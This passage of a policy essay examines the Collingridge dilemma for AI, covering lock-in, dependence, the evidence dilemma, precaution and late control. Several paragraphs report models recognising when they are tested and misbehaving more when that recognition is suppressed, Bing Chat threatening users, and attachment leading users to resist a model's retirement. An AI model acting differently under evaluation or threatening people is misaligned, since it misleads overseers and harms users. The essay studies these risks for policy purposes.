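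So the industry has not yet become the single dominant interest group that Callander fears, and its growth has created opponents as well as supporters. But a company needs much less power to stop a bill than to decide who is elected to Congress, and lobbyists can often do their work without public sympathy. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 hirings of lobbyists on AI issues in 2023, more than twice the number in 2022.

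Callander also thinks that politics can lock in the technology itself. The first companies in the market are also the first to gain political influence, which they can use against competitors as well as regulators. If a newcomer with a different technical approach is about to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers foresee this, so they stay close to the established approach and try to beat the leaders at it, which leaves other approaches unexplored.

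Suppose, for example, that the first companies all sell chatbots and persuade the government to require a safety certificate based on tests of conversation. A company with a different kind of system, perhaps one easier to supervise, would struggle to get the certificate, and its investors might prefer to fund another chatbot. Callander considers this lock-in a pure waste, with none of the benefits of lock-in through learning by doing. It would be a particular problem for supporters of early release, since one of the lessons might be that the first approach was wrong.

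### Lock-in without lobbying

A technology can become locked in even if nobody lobbies for it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) with a model of technologies that improve as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Makers learn from experience, large production runs cut costs, and some products become more useful when other people have them too.

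An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model in full. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, take whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and the other half prefer B. A buyer who prefers A gets a value of

a + r × (number who already have A) from A, and b + r × (number who already have B) from B,

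where a is larger than b, and r is the value that each earlier adoption adds. This buyer will choose B anyway if B's lead is greater than (a − b) / r.

Suppose a is 10, b is 8 and r is 0.1, and the other buyers have the opposite tastes. The critical lead is then 20. Until one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, all buyers follow their own tastes, and the lead drifts up and down like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Eventually one technology's lead passes 20 by chance. Every buyer then chooses it, so its lead keeps growing. Nobody could have predicted the winner from the buyers' tastes, and it need not be the technology that would have been better in the long run.

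The cost of reversing the outcome rises quickly as A's lead grows. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 per buyer would win back the people who naturally prefer B when A's lead has just reached 21, but the subsidy would have to exceed 98 when the lead is 1,000. Arthur concluded that timing is all-important under increasing returns, and that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process at the outset. In the model, buyers' sensible choices are enough to produce Collingridge's control problem.

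One of Arthur's examples is the car. In the 1890s, steam, electric and petrol engines competed to power it. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. Arthur cites engineering studies suggesting that steam might have been preferable if properly developed, although he advises caution about such claims.

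Lock-in is not inevitable. Some technologies become more expensive as more people adopt them, as hydroelectric power does once the best dam sites are taken. These technologies tend to share the market with their rivals. Competitors can also coexist if the gains from further adoption run out.

### How people and institutions come to depend on AI

Arthur's buyers simply keep what they first chose. With real AI products, different kinds of dependence form at very different speeds.

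People can form habits and attachments quickly, perhaps within weeks. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users protested within hours, and OpenAI restored the old model as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest and found attachment to the model in about 27 per cent and reliance on it for work in about 13 per cent. The posts came from only 381 accounts. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice, so a gentler change might have met less resistance. Still, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

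Firms usually need months or years to redesign work around AI. Once they have, AI's effects become harder to measure. In an experiment, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly decided whether programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. It concluded that the results did not reliably show how much AI speeds up programmers. To measure a technology's effects, researchers need people who will go without it, and these become scarce as the technology spreads, so entrenchment can worsen the information problem too.

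Workers may also lose the skills they hand over to AI, though the evidence on how fast this happens conflicts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study in which experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after their clinics introduced it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss after the AI was taken away. Skills can also disappear more slowly, through hiring. *Vibe Coding* (2026) warns that if companies stop hiring junior programmers, they will have no senior ones in five to ten years, just when they need people who can check the AI's work. Training replacements would take about as long.

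Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's lock-in to people who delegate work to AI. Checking an answer takes time, so each person may gain by accepting it unchecked. But if everybody does this, the information they all rely on gets worse, and one careful person cannot restore it. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best individually and all end up worse off. The argument is theoretical, and Hila thinks shared norms and institutional rules could prevent the bad outcome.

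A company can connect its software to an AI model in an afternoon. Over the following months, its programmers adapt their instructions to the model's quirks and write tests for its typical errors. They would have to redo some of this work to switch to another model. The same thing happens across the software industry. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes models, programming tools, benchmarks and engineers' skills as reinforcing one another.

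Governments buy slowly, so they will probably take years to become dependent on AI products, but they may take even longer to withdraw. A tax office that has replaced its caseworkers with an AI system would have to hire and train new caseworkers before it could switch the system off. Its government might hesitate to punish the supplier while it relies on the system to collect taxes.

Investment in infrastructure has a similar timescale. Companies take years to build data centres and power connections, and the money is then sunk, as with Collingridge's reactors. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which deals with AI's environmental risks, calls this infrastructure lock-in. Data centres are more flexible than reactors, though. The owner can run a different model on the same chips, so the investment commits them to large-scale computing more than to any particular AI product.

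Robots will probably spread more slowly than chatbots because, as Liu (2026) points out in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, each site needs capital, safety certification, maintenance and redesigned work. Once robots are installed, software updates can quickly give them new abilities. The factory bears the effects, while a model or platform provider elsewhere may control how much it costs to switch.

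Rivalry can make AI hard to control before anybody depends on it. Collingridge's point that a rival who pauses may fall behind applies to both AI companies and governments. American debates about regulation, for example, often center on whether it would help China, a question *Regulate or Compete?* examines. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that competition between states also distorts what regulators can learn from one another. Rivalry may be the most damaging mechanism for Collingridge's scheme, because it takes effect early, when control is supposed to be easy.

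AI models become entrenched fastest when developers publish their weights (their trained parameters). Within hours, the developer can no longer recall the model, even if nobody depends on it yet. OpenAI could not recall GPT-2, for example. But published weights make users less dependent on the company, since they can keep running the model after its developer withdraws it or raises prices. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats the choice between open and closed releases as already shaping AI's path.

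### Models, vendors and the industry

Companies replace AI products so often that it seems odd to call them entrenched. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, the longest run of any model except the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, 641 days after its release, after protests had delayed the retirement by six months. The company gave about two weeks' notice, and no nuclear power programme has ever been retired on such short notice.

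The wider market changes just as often. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models gain users rapidly and that their use stabilizes within weeks. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading models and the companies that make them change frequently, and that no single model dominates across uses. If increasing returns were as strong for individual models as they are in Arthur's example, one model should have come to dominate the market by now.

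Dependence on a vendor is harder to judge. Fradkin found that apps commonly use several models at once, but the data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models, so its customers may switch more readily than most. Demirer and colleagues, who had data from Microsoft's cloud service as well as OpenRouter, found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. Those firms could presumably switch, but they would have to adapt their software and end contracts.

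Most of the mechanisms above lead to another kind of dependence, on AI in general. The programmers in METR's experiment did not want to work without AI, whichever company supplied it. A firm that no longer trains junior staff needs some AI system, and a data centre can run any of them. Attachment to GPT-4o protected one model, but most people who lost it had another chatbot to turn to, and switching left them as dependent on chatbots as before.

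Defenders of the entrenchment argument can reply that models may change every few months while the direction of the whole industry stays fixed. Arthur's theory supports them. He distinguished a technology from its variants, the different designs available at any one time. In 1904 a buyer could choose among dozens of kinds of steam car, and petrol cars also came in many designs. Each improved petrol car made it harder for steam to catch up, so the rapid replacement of designs helped lock in petrol.

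Something similar may be happening in AI. Most leading language models share a basic design, the transformer, which developers train on huge amounts of data with specialised chips. According to *Expert Assessment*, a dominant design of this kind influences industry standards, education and research priorities. The AI researcher Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" to describe how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware, even if other ideas are just as good. Chip makers then improve the hardware for the winning idea, which widens its lead. Newcomers who copy the leaders' approach to avoid a political fight, as Callander describes, would narrow the field further.

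This reply shows that lock-in can occur despite fast turnover, but not that AI has locked in to a bad path. The transformer may simply be the best design available, and a better one could still displace it. The reply is more convincing about AI's place in society, because changing that would require many people and organisations to act together.

How much entrenchment matters depends on what people learn. If they learn that a model flatters its users, the developer can correct this in the next model, and early release works much as OpenAI says it does. If they learn that a company is careless with private conversations, customers can leave, with some difficulty. But if they find that pupils are no longer learning to write, switching chatbots will not help, and schools, families and every major vendor may have to change. Learning about effects of this last kind is the best reason for releasing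 AI widely, but entrenchment also makes them the hardest to correct.

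## The case for acting before the evidence is in

If AI becomes entrenched faster than people learn about it, governments may have to set rules before they know what harm it does. Those who favour this accept Collingridge's point that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and they don't expect forecasts to improve much. But they think waiting for proof is often the worse mistake.

### The evidence dilemma

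People working on AI policy usually call this problem the "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review for governments, was the first to describe it in full. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report, and 96 experts contributed. AI improves quickly and sometimes unexpectedly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. A sudden leap in AI's abilities during that wait could even make it impossible to reduce the harm.

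A year later, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic about early action. They warned that governments may entrench ineffective interventions and that some early rules may do harm. They also explained that evidence arrives slowly because developers hold much of it and have commercial reasons to keep it private, tests before release poorly predict what happens afterwards, and AI systems improve from month to month while major laws take years.

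The evidence dilemma differs somewhat from Collingridge's, in which waiting is a problem because the technology becomes entrenched. In the evidence dilemma, waiting is a problem mainly because people suffer harm in the meantime, and a government that finally has its evidence can presumably use it. Bengio and colleagues mention parts of the control problem elsewhere, for example that repairing a model many businesses use disrupts their work, but they don't make this part of the dilemma. They also count bad early rules as a harm in their own right, whereas Collingridge described early change as easy.

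If waiting to act on AI only exposes people to harm, a government can reasonably wait while AI is weak and the harm is small. But if waiting also makes AI harder to control, a year's delay makes the eventual remedy more difficult, even if no harm is visible that year.

### A moving target

The 2025 International AI Safety Report was partly out of date when it was published in January. Writing had finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note saying that on one of these tests, o3 had achieved a result that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach.

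Research on AI often lags behind the technology. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model a publication named was typically about nine months old at the time of publication. Developers replace model families every six to nine months, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). So by the time a typical study comes out, the developer has probably replaced the model, and any law based on the study will come later still.

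Readers may not notice, because researchers tend to generalise. *Frontier Lag* (Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a whole. But an old finding can still be true. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* notes that a 500-day-old study may remain authoritative about a past intervention, while a 20-day-old benchmark can already mislead.

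Whether a lesson from one AI model applies to the next depends largely on what causes the effect. People become attached to chatbots mostly because of human nature, which a new model doesn't change. Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing lonelier and seeing less of other people. A more capable companion might make these effects more common but is unlikely to eliminate them.

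Lessons about how firms cut corners should last too, because competition discourages long testing whatever model a company sells. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies still have the same reasons to keep quiet about faults, even though Bing Chat's own faults may reveal little about current models.

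Lessons about a model's own behaviour are less durable, especially if the model can tell when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on six models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one prompt typical of real use, the probe correctly identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Larger models seem to be better at recognising tests.

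A model may behave differently in a test than in real use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Tests can also overstate misbehavior because, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes, a model may behave badly in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

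It is unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and others that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on what they do. But it mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

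Tests of a weak model that cannot tell when it is being tested may be quite reliable, but they are poor evidence about a stronger successor that can. This is a problem for the argument for early release.

The moving-target argument also counts against some early rules, because rules about particular models go out of date along with the evidence. Bengio and colleagues give the example of governments that impose stricter duties on developers when the computing power used to train a model exceeds a threshold. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and the thresholds don't count this extra computing. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes recertifying AI systems as quickly as the evidence about them goes out of date, which for many models would mean at least every six to nine months. Rules about how companies behave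 need revising less often, so they are better candidates for early action.

### When delay costs more than a false alarm

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that some risks from AI can become harder to address as they become easier to understand. They treat AI as a complex system, whose overall behaviour is hard to infer from its many interacting parts. A small defect in a model can spread to every product built on that model, and then to the systems those products control.

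Kolt and colleagues compare this to a pandemic. Closing borders works best at the start, when officials know least about the disease, and achieves little once it is everywhere. The case for a strong intervention can therefore weaken as information improves. They advise regulators to act on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening safety standards after interim results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

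Their argument depends on how the costs grow. They say that when a failure spreads, the cost of delay often multiplies, while the cost of early safeguards rises steadily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interim tests suggest a 20 per cent chance of a dangerous fault in a popular stock-trading tool, and the full tests will take another six months. Safeguards cost $1 million a month. A real fault would do $1 million of damage if regulators act today, and the damage would double with every month they wait.

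Acting now costs $6 million in safeguards plus an expected $0.2 million in damage, or $6.2 million in total. Waiting costs nothing if there is no fault and $64 million if there is one, an average of $12.8 million. The regulators should therefore act, even though the safeguards will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. But if the damage grew by $1 million a month instead of doubling, waiting would cost only $1.4 million on average and would be the better choice.

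The argument is therefore strong for software flaws and other failures that can spread through connected systems, but weaker for a slow loss of writing skills among pupils. Kolt and colleagues themselves think AI systems with few connections to others pose less severe risks, and they leave setting thresholds for particular cases to future research.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) presents its argument as a refinement of the precautionary principle, a doctrine of European environmental law. It gives three conditions for applying the principle: a harm is scientifically uncertain, it would be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing is riskier than taking a proportionate measure. In practice, the principle often requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. Critics object that the principle fails a cost-benefit test because it makes people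 give up too many of the gains from new technology.

A more exact version is available for a decision maker who, like Collingridge's planner in 1908, cannot list all the possible outcomes. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), the decision maker puts everything missing from the list into a single residual category and gives it a weight, μ. Suppose that in this category the cautious option turns out better than the risky one by at least δ. Then caution is the right choice if

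μ × δ > the risky option's weighted advantage across the outcomes on the list.

If a new technology looks better than caution by 10 on the known outcomes, and μ is 0.1, then δ has to be more than 100 for caution to be the better choice. So precaution requires either a lot of weight on the unknown or very bad surprises.

Nobody can measure μ or δ, and disagreements about precaution are often about their values. The condition also assumes that surprises favour the cautious option. Collingridge's examples, such as smog and lead poisoning, were unpleasant surprises, but AI might also lead to unexpected medicines. Someone who expects good surprises to balance bad ones has no reason to be more cautious than the known risks require.

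### The dispute over evidence-based policy

During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues called for more evidence before major legislation. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of the risks. The researchers feared that significant laws might do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand those risks. They also wanted research to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk AI adds to that of existing technologies such as search engines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and likewise called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

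Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what they can easily measure. Researchers therefore notice when a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but can miss the subtler biases that remain after its developer has trained it not to make such statements. A good safety record is also little evidence about disasters that have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings.

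Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for evidence to a tactic of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. The lead industry did much the same when Needleman's results appeared. They add that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement, including a vice president at Meta, had business ties it did not disclose. The group later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a good reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong, since companies can exploit a demand for evidence even when the demand is sensible.

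More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule that packets must list their ingredients is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because such rules produce the missing evidence.

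They propose 15 goals of this kind. For example, governments could protect whistleblowers and require developers to register frontier models, report serious incidents, publish risk assessments and let outsiders check them. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals, and the United Kingdom had met one by setting up a government institute to study AI. Bengio and colleagues report that several jurisdictions, including China, the EU and the United States, have since begun to introduce more measures to generate evidence, though it is too early to tell how useful they will be.

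Bommasani's group would welcome much of this. In a 2024 statement, it called for more transparency, suggested a registry of capable models, and asked for monitoring of harm after release. Casper and colleagues thought the statement's milestones were too vague. By 2025 the group was putting more emphasis on what governments could do, and Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview with Bommasani, presents policy as a way to produce evidence faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) starts from the evidence dilemma and explores similar tools, including access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, also calls on policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers. The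 remaining disagreement is about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what companies may build or sell.

Better evidence won't solve the control problem, however, if the industry can block the law by the time the evidence arrives, as Callander fears. As a partial remedy, Bommasani and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint that matches possible events, such as a model gaining a specific ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether something will happen may still agree on what to do if it does. Some developers have voluntarily adopted such "if-then commitments", and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends applying the principle to states. It points out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Agreeing on a response beforehand would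 save time, but somebody would still have to notice the event, which is harder if models can recognise when they are being tested.

### Learning without wide release

Some evidence can be gathered before a product reaches the public, a process that economists who model the problem call lab learning. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find early warning signs, or "canaries", named after the birds that once warned coal miners of bad air. Researchers choose an event that concerns them, such as language models damaging a political system, and ask experts for milestones on the way to it. The experts discuss only what they know first-hand. A machine-learning researcher, for example, might describe where current methods fail, and each limitation becomes a milestone.

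The experts then draw a graph of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with arrows to many others. If better memory would allow progress on five other abilities and better speech recognition on only one, regulators with limited time should watch progress on memory.

This method can show that a worrying ability is getting closer. Cremer and Whittlestone hope that the warning would give the public time to debate it, perhaps through citizen juries. But the method cannot show how people will use the ability, and the graph contains only what the experts have thought of. The method therefore helps more with judging when foreseen dangers are near than with Collingridge's problem of ignorance.

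Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, start from the Collingridge dilemma and study how people will react to a future technology by simulating it. They vary the technology's features or the rules that govern it, and measure what volunteers do. Their best-known work is on whom driverless cars should save in an unavoidable crash. People wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy one that protected its passengers. One of these experiments, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world. The research has informed policy recommendations and some legislation.

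About a decade ago, well before ChatGPT, other researchers had people play repeated prisoner's dilemma games with software. Participants cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. This finding now matters in practice because companies use AI agents to deal with customers.

Such experiments have limits. Volunteers may not behave like real users, since people are bad at predicting their own feelings even in familiar situations, and researchers can't check their results against a world that doesn't exist yet. An experiment that lasts an afternoon also won't show how ten years of using AI affects a skill. And researchers have to know which effects to test for. Rahwan and colleagues imagine an experiment that could have revealed social media's effects on self-esteem before social media existed, but they know to look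 for those effects because they have already appeared.

Regulators can also supervise small trials. Under the EU's AI Act, countries must set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers test a system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* notes that the authority can suspend or end a test that reveals serious risks. A trial lasting a few weeks might well have shown that people become attached to chatbots, but not the effects on schools and jobs that appear only with wide use.

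### When early rules fix the wrong thing in place

The main objection to early rules is that they can become entrenched too. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984. Read literally, the Act allowed people to be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse. The legal scholar Tim Wu was still calling for a fix in 2013. Chesterman also mentions a 2001 moratorium that left the United States behind in stem-cell research. But the moratorium followed lobbying by Christian groups, so it is poor evidence about rules that governments make because they lack information.

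Supporters of regulation often cite drug safety as a success. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* describes how thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, after which the United States required rigorous clinical trials of new drugs. The case shows that lawmakers can write a rule for a whole class of products without knowing what is wrong with any particular one, because the rule can require each company to find out before it sells its drug. It doesn't show that lawmakers can write good rules before they have evidence, since they acted after the disaster.

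The objection is strongest against detailed substantive rules. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but they defend using a computing-power threshold to decide which developers must register their models. If the threshold is wrong, some companies fill in unnecessary forms until the government changes it, whereas a ban based on the same threshold may deprive the public of benefits that nobody ever sees. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know and revise their controls as they learn more, which is easier if they wrote the rules with revision in mind.

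Casper and colleagues probably underestimate how political even paperwork can become. A large company can afford lawyers to complete a risk assessment, while a small rival may struggle. Once the large company has paid to comply, it has a reason to defend the requirement, just as Callander expects established firms to defend technical standards that suit them.

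## The case that late control works better than the dilemma suggests

Some critics of Collingridge think governments can often still control a technology after it has spread, which would reduce the need to act early. For example, rich countries cleaned up car exhausts and stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, in both cases decades after the products came into wide use.

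### Knowledge and control as separate conditions

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes the fullest argument of this kind in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He agrees with Collingridge that knowledge and control tend to conflict. But Collingridge held that people gain knowledge and lose control as a technology ages, while Parson treats knowledge and control as conditions that vary from risk to risk. Regulators have enough knowledge when their understanding of how an activity causes harm lets them choose a remedy. They have enough control when they have the technical skill, legal authority and political support to apply it.

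Collingridge drew mostly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s. Parson thinks industrial democracies did much better in the following decades, and he sorts their successes into three groups.

In the first group, the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, and engineers can work out what it will emit before anyone uses it. Most of the big successes in environmental regulation belong to this group. The rules still come late because companies resist them, usually successfully at first. But Parson thinks the regulators' position strengthens over time. As sales grow, it becomes harder to deny that the pollution matters, and as engineers find ways to reduce it, companies can no longer claim that this is impossible or ruinously expensive.

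Callander expects nearly the opposite, that growth will give an industry the votes and money to block new laws. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how visible the harm is and how cheaply companies can remove it.

The second group consists of complex systems that can fail catastrophically, such as civil aviation and nuclear power. Knowledge of these systems is poor because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but control is strong. Engineers add layers of backup, a few skilled organisations run the systems and learn from minor failures, and almost nobody opposes strict safety rules.

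Nuclear power was Collingridge's main example of an uncontrollable technology, yet Parson counts it as a success. The Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people in the short term, and a United Nations estimate put the eventual cancer deaths at about 4,000. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010. So the United States could in theory have replaced its coal plants with Chernobyl-type reactors, had three such disasters a year, and still had fewer deaths than coal caused.

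This is a good reply to people who expected nuclear power to kill on a huge scale, but a weaker one to Collingridge, whose main objection was that reactors were inflexible. Parson's count of successes also leaves out nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons, two problems he considers unresolved.

The third group is scientific research that might have had disastrous results. In the 1970s, some biologists feared that the first experiments combining DNA from different organisms would release something dangerous. Later, some physicists worried that new particle colliders might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Nobody could calculate these risks reliably, but public agencies could withhold funding, and the scientists knew one another and could debate the risks. The biologists paused their work and resumed it under stricter laboratory rules. Nothing terrible happened,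 although Parson admits that this may have been luck.

### How control caught up with cars and CFCs

Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not work out until around 1950 that sunlight was turning exhaust gases into Los Angeles smog. California required exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year, and the federal government followed two years later. In 1970 Congress ordered emissions cuts of about 90 per cent by the middle of the decade. Car makers won delays, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and the full limits on carbon monoxide and unburned fuel were in force by 1981. The first modest controls therefore came about 15 years after the discovery and the strict ones after about 30.

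Governments brought chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under control faster. Companies had sold these chemicals since about 1930, first for refrigerators and later for aerosol sprays. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Governments agreed to limit production worldwide in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and developed countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996, 22 years after the discovery. Control was easier because a few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the substitutes.

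Parson puts both smog and CFCs in the first of three groups of risks that societies have managed badly, those in which scientists discover that something causes harm in a previously unknown way. Some scientists sincerely doubt the discovery at first, and companies whose business it threatens raise doubts too. Regulators may also need new laws and new expertise. This process caused much of the delay in both cases, and we should expect similar delays whenever a widely used product turns out to be harmful in a way nobody had thought of.

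Late control of this kind succeeds only if, in Parson's words, "nature is sufficiently forgiving". The damage has to build up gradually and remain reversible. Smog disperses within days, so the air improves as soon as cars emit less. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s. If the ozone layer had collapsed suddenly in 1980, the treaty would have come too late. Late control also doesn't help people whose health has already suffered.

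Climate change is a serious exception to the record of successful late control. Parson points out that scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and he attributes most of the later controversy to interests that opposed controls. Governments had the knowledge early but still found it very hard to act, as we would expect from Collingridge's account of entrenchment.

### Why the record may not carry over to AI

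Parson's other two hard groups describe AI better. In one, the harm depends on how people react to a technology. Nobody could have worked out from a smartphone's components how it would affect teenagers' social lives. Parson expects this kind of risk from technologies with many possible uses, especially when an immediate benefit tempts people and the harm comes later. Regulators learn about the harm only after the technology is widely used. They then have to regulate people's behaviour, which is difficult to monitor, and doing so raises objections about personal freedom.

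The last group is loosely defined technologies, in which Parson includes AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each name covers many activities with different risks, so a law aimed at the whole category may restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. Developers can also often avoid such a law with a small technical change, as researchers did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

It therefore makes more sense to classify AI's individual risks than AI as a whole. Data centres' use of electricity and water is a familiar problem that regulators can assess before construction. Crashes by driverless cars are fairly familiar too. But people's attachment to chatbots and pupils' loss of writing skills depend on social reactions, so Parson's examples of success are weak evidence on whether governments will correct these problems in time.

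Losing control of an advanced AI system would most resemble the catastrophic failures in his second group. Aviation became safe because a limited number of careful organisations run it and almost everyone supports strict rules. Only a few companies build frontier models, but anyone can run a model once its developer has published the weights, and people agree much less about what the rules should be.

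Parson expected hard cases to become more common, and he did not recommend waiting. He wanted regulators to consider more speculative harms, to accept some excessive control as a precaution, and to be able to tighten or loosen the rules as they learned more. He even suggested restricting some research, and conceded that these measures would shift power from elected bodies to experts. Although he thought the dilemma was less disabling than it sounds, his advice on new technologies is close to that of people who favour early rules.

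### Judging purposes early, or leaving inventors alone

Liebert and Schmidt question whether people know as little about a technology early on as Collingridge claimed. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* they argue that he pictured society as standing outside technology, predicting its effects and trying to steer it. They think much of today's research, which they call "technoscience", has practical goals from the start. Even when nobody can foresee its effects, people can ask what it is for and whether they want it, and the researchers can join that debate.

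This works well for some AI products. If a company designs a companion app to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, critics can object to that aim without waiting for a study of its users. But a product with a good purpose can still do harm. Chemists developed CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, as a safer replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. The approach is also less useful for general-purpose language models, which have no particular purpose to judge, than for specific products built on them.

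Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, draws the opposite lesson from people's ignorance about new technologies. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he defends "permissionless innovation", which doesn't require inventors to get prior approval, and calls the precautionary alternative a "mother, may I" approach. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* contrasts his view with the belief, which it treats as a myth, that governments can design early rules "just right". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that cites Thierer on the "precautionary mindset", also argues that lawmakers' instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the reasons for it.

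On this view, belief in the Collingridge dilemma can itself do harm. People who think control will soon be impossible have a motive to restrict a technology before they know which uses are dangerous, and many of the restrictions will then fall on harmless uses.

But ignorance alone does not favour either side. Thierer's approach works only if governments can deal with harms after they appear, so it depends on a record like the one Parson describes. The approach is reasonable for a new photo-editing program, whose faults the developer can correct quickly, but much harder to defend for something that could do sudden or permanent damage.

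### AI as normal technology

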